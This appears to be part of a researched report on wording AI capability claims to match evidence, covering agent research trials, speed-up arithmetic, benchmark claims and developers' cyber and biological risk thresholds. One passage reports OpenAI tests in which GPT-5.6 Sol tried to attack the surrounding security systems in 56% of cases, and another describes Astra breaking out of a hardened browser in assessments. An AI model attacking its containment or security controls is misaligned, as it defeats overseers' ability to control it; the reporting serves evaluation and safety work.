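Naam is right that staff records are a better guide than a benchmark horizon for someone deciding what to delegate at a company like OpenAI. The ratios of 33 and 41 are much less reliable because they combine an extrapolated horizon, two possible standards of human speed and two different collections of tasks, and METR's collection isn't a sample of AI companies' work. To measure how well test scores predict results at work, OpenAI would have to give several models the same random selection of staff requests and compare their results with their test scores.

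### Agents on unpublished research questions

Staff requests are usually for pieces of a project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could handle a whole one. The test used two papers that were under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agent could not look up their findings or have learned them in training. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agent each paper's central question and asked it to write a publishable paper of its own. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

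The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits and full internet access. It completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents' main weakness was in how they pursued their proposals. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, the reviewers found some of the proposed directions impressive. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up when they failed. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course substantially after that. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent.

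AI reviewers warned the agents about many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether the first scaffold had caused the failures. Nearly all the same failures appeared, which makes that explanation less likely. But two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail both in a quarter of such studies.

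The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had spent months on the question themselves and may have preferred their own way of answering it. Nobody gave a human team the same question and six days, so the study doesn't show that people would have done better in that time. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that conference decisions are unreliable, since NeurIPS would probably reject about half of the papers it accepts if it repeated the process. That is a strong reason to doubt a narrow rejection, but these two scores were far from the borderline and both reviewers were confident.

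The result is consistent with METR's study of patches. The agents succeeded at the tasks that benchmarks for AI research usually measure, such as writing code and running experiments, but failed at choosing experiments that would answer the question. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of them.

### Why success on a test may not carry over

One common cause is missing context. The problems in coding benchmarks come from discussions between people who know the project. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that these discussions were often long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Benchmark makers try to turn each one into a self-contained task. At work, somebody has to supply the context, and that can take as long as the job itself. If a maintainer could fix a bug in 20 minutes but needs 15 to explain the project's unwritten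 rules and 10 to check the patch, delegating the fix takes five minutes longer, even when the patch is perfect.

Another reason test results may not predict results at work is that many goals at work are hard to check. An agent repairing a bug can run the tests, see them fail and try again. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no comparable way to tell whether they had answered a research question, and they stopped too early. A high score on tasks with instant feedback may therefore be partly due to the feedback. Work that is hard to check also takes more effort to review. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before they scale it up, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

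Finally, AI may speed up only part of a job, as in the earlier example of researchers who still have to wait for experiments. Let a project take time T without AI, and let AI make a share s of it k times as fast. The remaining work still takes (1 − s)T, and the accelerated part takes sT/k. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

T/((1 − s)T + sT/k) = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes 40% of a project ten times as fast, then s = 0.4 and k = 10:

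1/(0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56

If AI does 40% of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.56 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 1.67, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Extending the tenfold gain to 60% of the work would raise the speed-up to 2.17. If people also have to spend a tenth of the project's original time checking the AI's output, the 1.56 falls to 1.35.

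A benchmark can give some idea of k, the speed-up on tasks AI can do, but s, the share of work AI can do, depends on the workplace. With a tenfold speed-up on those tasks, a firm where AI can do 10% of the work speeds up overall by a factor of only 1.1. The same test score can therefore accompany very different gains at two firms, even if it measures the model's ability perfectly.

As AI speeds up some steps, the others take up a larger share of the project's time. In the first example, the work that AI doesn't speed up grows from 60% of the total to 94%. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks in its own research, and says computing power may become a tighter limit. METR reported no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to thezvi, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

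The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the project stays the same. If people work on something else while the agent runs, they may get more done overall even though each project takes just as long. They may also take on projects they would never have started without AI.

### Why tests can understate value

That last possibility is the main reason to think tests can understate AI's usefulness. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that cheaper AI lets businesses do things that used to take too much specialist time. OpenAI sells the models, so it has an interest in the argument, but the economics are sound. Suppose a market analysis is worth $300 to a small firm. A specialist would charge $1,000, so the firm does without. With AI the analysis costs $200, including an employee's time to check it, and the firm gains $100.

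A study of time saved on the firm's existing tasks would miss this gain, because the analysis was not one of those tasks. Valuing the gain at the $800 difference from the specialist's price would overstate it, as with the dashboard that a researcher would have skipped without AI.

Users can also choose which tasks to give AI, while a benchmark averages over all its tasks. If agents at OpenAI received equal numbers of requests to monitor training runs, answer technical questions, build training environments and write code for running models, they would succeed at 51% overall. A researcher who delegated only the monitoring and the questions would see a 76% success rate. Choosing tasks this way works only if people can tell beforehand which requests will go well, and METR's trial of experienced developers suggests they may misjudge this.

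Some benefits of coding agents go to people other than the user. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI attributes the drop to its coding agents and knows of no other human-run support channel that took over the questions. A coding benchmark would not measure the time this frees for the support teams. A test of agents working alone would also not measure the help they give in conversation. For example, Infobae reports that one OpenAI researcher had the main idea for an improvement to GPT-6.2 Astra, but it started to work well only after the company's Codex agent suggested a change.

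OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents that fail half the time. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 would rather have the newest internal model than the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. In another survey, of 101 employees, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the best coding agents. But the respondents build the product and were answering hypothetical questions, and the researchers don't pay for their agents themselves. An experiment that took the agents away from randomly chosen teams for three months would show how much work the teams lose without them.

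## How to word a claim so that it matches its evidence

Few studies connect test scores to results at work, so readers of a capability claim need to see what was measured and what the writer inferred. Stating the claim in eight parts shows them this. The table fills in those parts for the hypothetical bug-repair test, counting the 65 patches that repaired the fault rather than the 80 that passed the checks.

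| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2 of the model, with the vendor's coding agent |
| Tasks | 100 bugs from public open-source projects |
| Conditions | One attempt per bug, a $5 limit and no human help |
| Success rule | The automated checks passed, and an engineer confirmed the repair |
| Rate with its uncertainty | 65% (95% interval 56% to 74%) |
| Comparison | Version 1 repaired 50 of the same bugs |
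| Date | October 2026 |
| Inference beyond the test, with its reason | The rate on our own bugs will probably be lower, because our bug reports are shorter |

Some claims need different details. An existence claim includes the number of attempts instead of a rate, and an effect claim includes the size of the effect. A headline has room for only two or three parts of a claim, so it should keep those that would change what readers do. A manager with private code would act differently if they knew the bugs were public, so the headline should describe the tasks, and the $5 limit can come later.

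Adding "may" or "could" doesn't narrow a claim. "The system may be able to repair most software bugs" still covers all software, and no test result could prove it wrong.

For comparisons, Oh prefers "ranks first on this benchmark" to "state-of-the-art". People may read even "ranks first" as a claim of general superiority, so Oh suggests adding how many tasks the model wins and how large its lead is. The scoring rule also matters. When Oh compared the same forecasting models on the same datasets, the model with the better average failed at least one of Oh's three checks in 62% of pairs with absolute errors and in 75% with squared errors, which give large misses more weight.

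### Five claims rewritten

"GPT-6 Astra has solved ARC-AGI-3" leaves out the harness, which heavily affects the score. "Solved" also suggests that the score is the share of games completed.

> In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness at max reasoning effort, and 98.6% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games, and scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline.

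A full version would add a confidence interval. Readers can't calculate one from these percentages, because each game's score is a matter of degree.

"AI can do 16-hour tasks" implies that AI can reliably do any work that takes a person 16 hours. It omits the 50% success rate and the limit to software tasks.

> In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, working without human help, would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person new to the code at least 16 hours. A program scored the work. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Earlier models did worse on METR's messier tasks, so the success rate is probably lower on work with vague goals.

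"AI matches professionals" treats success on separate documents as success in a whole occupation.

> In an OpenAI test in September 2025, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of blind comparisons (95% interval roughly 41% to 54%). The test used 220 self-contained tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations, with full instructions and no feedback.

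Anyone who wants to make the claim about a 2026 model needs a newer score, preferably from human graders.

The other two claims understate what AI can do. "AI slows developers down" applies a result from 16 developers using early-2025 tools to all developers and tools.

> In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%) on tasks in their own large open-source projects when they could use AI. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. We infer that newer tools probably save such developers time, because METR's follow-up estimates pointed that way and some developers who expected large savings did not take part in the follow-up. However, the follow-up intervals include zero effect.

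"AI gives novices no help in biology" mistakes an inconclusive result for proof of no effect.

In a randomised trial in mid-2025, 4 of 77 novices with access to AI models completed three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have made success anything from much less likely to more than twice as likely. Newer models may help more, though this is an inference from the fact that the models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences.

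Correcting the claim to "AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful" would be just as wrong, because the interval for that estimate also includes the possibility of no effect.

### What a failed test can rule out

A claim that AI cannot do something requires serious elicitation, and the result must also fall well short of the level in question.

Part of that margin is for chance. Suppose a system fails all ten attempts at a task. The highest success rate that would still produce ten failures 5% of the time is the solution of:

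(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 26%

Ten failures therefore can't rule out a system that succeeds one time in four. A hundred failures would lower the limit to about 3%.

The margin also has to cover better set-ups that someone may find later. Changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3%. An evaluator who had seen only the first score and claimed that Sol could not reach 30% would have been wrong.

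Suppose a developer considers a 50% success rate on some task dangerous, and better set-ups have raised the success rate by as much as 25 percentage points in the past. A measured rate of 10% then supports the claim that the model is below the danger level, but a rate of 35% doesn't. The developer needs an even wider margin if users can give the model new tools after release.

### How developers word safety thresholds

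OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the precautions for each. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. The wording describes the state of the evidence, which consisted of expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests, and doesn't mean that Astra had the capability. It was still meaningful, because OpenAI had placed earlier models below Critical and now paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter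 security controls.

By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) changed the wording to "meets". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

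These results are strong evidence that Astra can do such things. But the first condition for Critical requires success against "many" systems, and the announcement describes only a few. Unless OpenAI has evidence it did not publish, success against many systems is an inference from those few.

OpenAI also limits the claim with the words "with the right tools and access", which its *Safety overview* (2026) repeats at launch. The published ExploitBench results came from a special access level rather than the default product, so they show what the model can do but not what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

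*Path to Astra* words another result carefully. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra "made no such attempts in these tests". OpenAI adds that the figures describe test conditions without safeguards, not normal use. Including the number of tests would help, because no attempts in ten tests is much weaker evidence than none in a thousand.

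#### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says the company treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

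The phrase "treats as having" describes a decision about precautions. Three weeks earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, but it applies the protections anyway. The CB-1 label therefore doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 can help a beginner make a weapon.

"Not CB-2" is a negative claim, so it needs elicitation and a margin. Anthropic made this claim because Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of that model's disqualifying weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Specific weaknesses like these are better evidence than a low score alone, because they help explain why the model would fail.

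Refusals had lowered scores in some tests of Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic ran those tests on an earlier version without safeguards. But Anthropic says some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version, so the switch may have made the model look weaker in another way.

The margin is hard to judge. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it 0. In another exercise, teams used AI to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease, and graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. Only five teams took part, and they produced plans rather than a finished weapon, but the result suggests a narrower margin than the ratings do. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB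 Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out how much the conclusion depends on human-intensive evaluations.

The thresholds can change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so a claim that a model is "not CB-2" should include the version of the threshold used.

The Opus 5.5 card makes another negative claim with little room for error. Anthropic says its internal measures "do not show" that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR's later estimates put AI's contribution close to that level, but they are very uncertain and cover a slightly later period, so they don't refute Anthropic's statement. Still, neither organisation's evidence supports the stronger claim that "AI has not doubled the pace".

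### When a claim goes out of date

*Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) proposes that every score carry an expiry date, a statement of what it covers and a grade for the type of evidence. Reliability would be capped at 0.70 for ratings by AI models or crowd workers, 0.85 for automatic measures, 0.95 for controlled human studies and 1 for mathematical proofs. A crowd rating might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study for months and a proof indefinitely. An expired score would count as uncertain, not as disproved.

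They also want evaluators to state how they combine scores. A system that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence has an average of 0.79, which hides its poor accuracy. On a public leaderboard of 54 models, none of the five with the best averages was among the five with the best lowest scores. However, one of the leaderboard's ten tests is translation, where even good work scores far below 1 on the measure used, so ranking models by their lowest score may largely rank them by how well they translate.

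The expiry dates are the least developed part of the proposal. Gilda and Gilda did not measure how quickly scores lose their value, and they acknowledge that the paper has no large-scale validation. They base the 0.70 limit partly on a study that found models' explanations were only 25% to 39% faithful. That study tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, not how accurately they grade.

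They expect some teams to rerun old tests just to renew the date, and say this would not lift weak evidence above its limit. But rerunning a contaminated benchmark would give a misleading score a new date.

An expiry date treats all claims alike, although different events make them obsolete. A conclusion about what AI can do now goes out of date, but it will always be true that Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026.

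| Claim | What can make it out of date |
|---|---|
| This version of the model has done X | Nothing, though someone may find a fault in the test |
| This system succeeds at a given rate | A change in the model, its scaffold or the tasks |
| This model is the best | Any new release |
| AI cannot do X | A new model, or a better set-up for an old one |
| AI changes people's results by a given amount | New tools, or new ways of working with them |

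A claim about the best result can become outdated within months. The best system completed 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in July 2026 and 41.3% in November, so "about one in six" was a fair summary in July but far too low by November.

### What reporting checklists ask for

Several published checklists would give writers the information they need for the eight parts. Bean and colleagues based one on their review of benchmarks. They recommend that benchmark makers publish their answers in an appendix and give a reason for every item they skip. People can also apply the checklist to existing benchmarks or use it when adapting a benchmark to a new field.

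Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card with four entries: what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, which conditions the evaluators varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under other assumptions. The first entry can change how a result should be worded. In their experiments, one small model had the same accuracy on two tests, but a method that accounts for difficulty gave it a lower ability score on the test with easier questions. An evaluator could correctly report equal accuracy, but whether the model was equally good at both tests depended on the method.

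Gilda and Gilda add that evaluators should number the versions of their output format and have their software warn users when a sample is too small. The format of their own evaluation software changed 13 times in five weeks. They also found that their routine tests had missed a bug that recorded every failed script as a success.

Checklists only help if someone enforces them. At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of papers claim state-of-the-art results in their abstracts, and Oh argues that authors who word their results more cautiously are at a disadvantage. Oh therefore wants conferences to have reviewers check whether the wording matches the reported statistics, which requires no new experiments. For example, authors should not claim to "significantly outperform" rival methods if their own method loses on many of the tasks.

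### Whether narrow claims are any use for decisions

A minister drafting rules or a manager buying software wants to know what AI will do in their own setting next year. They can't learn that from a precise sentence about 220 tasks in September 2025, and they often can't wait for a better study. If careful writers report only what the tests measured, decision-makers may turn to people who make bolder claims with less evidence.

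Oh agrees that averages help people find good models, but argues that someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its average over 57 subjects may get a model that is weak in chemistry. This is Oh's reply to the objection that engineers with deadlines need to know only which model is best on average.

The broader objection is right that decisions need forecasts. A forecast can go beyond the data if the writer labels it and states its assumptions. Suppose the company with the bug-repair system tries it on 30 of its own recent bugs, and it repairs 12. The managers could write:

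> We expect the system to repair about 40% of next quarter's bugs, and would be surprised by less than 20% or more than 60%. This assumes that the new bugs resemble the 30 we tried and that we keep the same model.

This forecast is enough for the company to decide when to use the system. If an engineer needs an hour to repair a bug and half an hour to check a patch, the system saves time only if it succeeds more than 50% of the time, so the company should not use it for everything. If checking takes 15 minutes, the system needs to succeed just over 25% of the time, and using it is probably worthwhile. A colleague who disagrees can challenge a particular assumption, for instance by pointing out that a better model is due next month.

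Weak evidence can also justify strong action. Oh points to GRADE, a medical framework that rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. OpenAI acted similarly in August, when it tightened security around Astra after preliminary tests. Waiting for proof could have done far more harm than a few weeks of unnecessary precautions, and OpenAI did not have to exaggerate its evidence to justify those precautions.

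People who repeat a forecast can still drop its labels, as happened with the qualifications on METR's chart. Writers can reduce the risk by putting the main assumption in the same sentence as the number. "About 40% of bugs like the 30 we tried" is harder to misquote than "about 40%" with a note at the end.
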